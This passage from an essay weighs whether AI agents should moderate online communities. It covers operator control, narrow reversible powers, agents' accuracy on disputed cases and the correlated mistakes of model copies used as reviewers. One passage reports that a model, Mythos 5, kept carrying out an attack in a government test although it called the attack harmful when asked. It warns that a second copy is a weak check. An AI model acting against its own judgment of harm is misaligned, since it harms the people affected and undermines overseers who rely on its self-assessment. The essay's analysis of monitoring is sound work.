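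A rule against agents is hard to enforce. As The Context points out, the Fedora account had a long and apparently human history, so such a rule would not have caught it. If only honest operators obey the rule, it removes the agents whose operators the community could have held responsible. The rule is still useful because it lets moderators remove a hidden agent as soon as they discover it, without having to prove harm.

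At the other extreme, a community could treat an agent with a long record like a person with the same record. *The Two-Class Problem of AI Contributors* (Kai, 2026), written by an AI agent that contributes to open-source projects, defends part of this view. It distinguishes agents that send one patch and disappear from those that keep an identity, answer reviewers and come back, and argues that a maintainer should look differently at the fourth patch from an agent whose first three were good. Kai had three changes merged into one project and one rejected by another, and agreed with the rejection.

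That is sensible for patches, and Kai doesn't ask for power over other contributors. The argument is harder to extend to moderators because the operator may have changed the model since the agent earned its record. Kai signs its work with a cryptographic key, but this shows only that the same key was used each time, not who holds it or which model is using it.

None of the seven criteria requires an overseer to be human, so those who favour equal eligibility could fairly argue that the criteria should apply to everyone and that prejudice is a poor reason to reject a good judge. But an agent can meet the first criterion only through its operator, who can rewrite its instructions at any time and so controls any power it is given. An operator with three moderation agents should therefore have only one place among the overseers, and none if the operator would be unsuitable for the role.

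A middle position gives agents narrow, reversible powers under a named operator, as Wikipedia's bot approval does. Legal scholars have made similar proposals. *Toward Web 4.0* describes one by Baeyaert, who would give AI limited recognition in particular fields while leaving final liability with people.

This position has the best support from the cases so far. If a forum receives 600 reports a day and each takes a volunteer two minutes, reviewing them all takes 20 hours. If 540 are obvious spam, an agent that hides those posts saves 18 of those hours. With an error rate of 1%, it would wrongly hide five or six posts a day, which is a minor harm if their authors can ask a person to restore them.

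### Are agents better judges?

As reviewers, agents can read every report at any hour, and they don't get bored or give in to a persistent contributor out of fatigue. They may also apply a rule the same way to a newcomer and to a moderator's friend.

How well AI agents judge depends on the task. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that agents do best where a computer can check the result and mistakes show up quickly, as in programming. They struggle more in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to do the checking. Some moderation is like programming, such as determining whether a link leads to malware. Deciding whether a bitter remark is harassment is more like law, and the 2026 study of 24 Reddit communities found that AI models did worse on cases that divided moderators than on undisputed ones.

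That study tested models on past decisions, and Reid and colleagues were writing about agents in general. Neither shows what happens to a community over a year when agents can ban its members. A forum could begin to find out by having an agent record what it would do, and why, while people make the real decisions. After several hundred cases, other moderators could compare the two sets of reasons without knowing which were the agent's.

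Consistency is only an advantage if the decisions are right. Reid and colleagues note that small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, and that models' confidence often doesn't match their accuracy. Someone who finds a phrasing that gets an insult past one agent can use it against every copy of that agent, whereas they would have to fool human moderators one at a time.

Copies also give poor second opinions. The table shows what happens over 1,000 cases when three reviewers each judge 10% of cases wrongly and the majority decides.

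| Reviewers | Wrong decisions by the majority |
| --- | --- |
| Three whose mistakes are unrelated | 28 |
| Three copies that share half of their mistakes | 58 |
| Three copies that share all of their mistakes | 100 |

In the second row, adding more copies can't bring the number below 50, because all of them get the same 50 cases wrong.

In the replays of the UK government's test, Mythos 5 continued the attack even though it often called the attack harmful when asked directly. Asking a separate copy to judge an action may therefore catch some of the acting copy's mistakes, but a community shouldn't treat the second copy's approval as independent.

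The agents on a panel should use models from different developers and belong to different operators. Even then, similar training could lead them to make the same mistakes, so the community would have to measure how often they are wrong together. An appeal against an agent's decision should go to a person who has time to read the case from the beginning. A person who sees only the agent's summary may repeat the original mistake.
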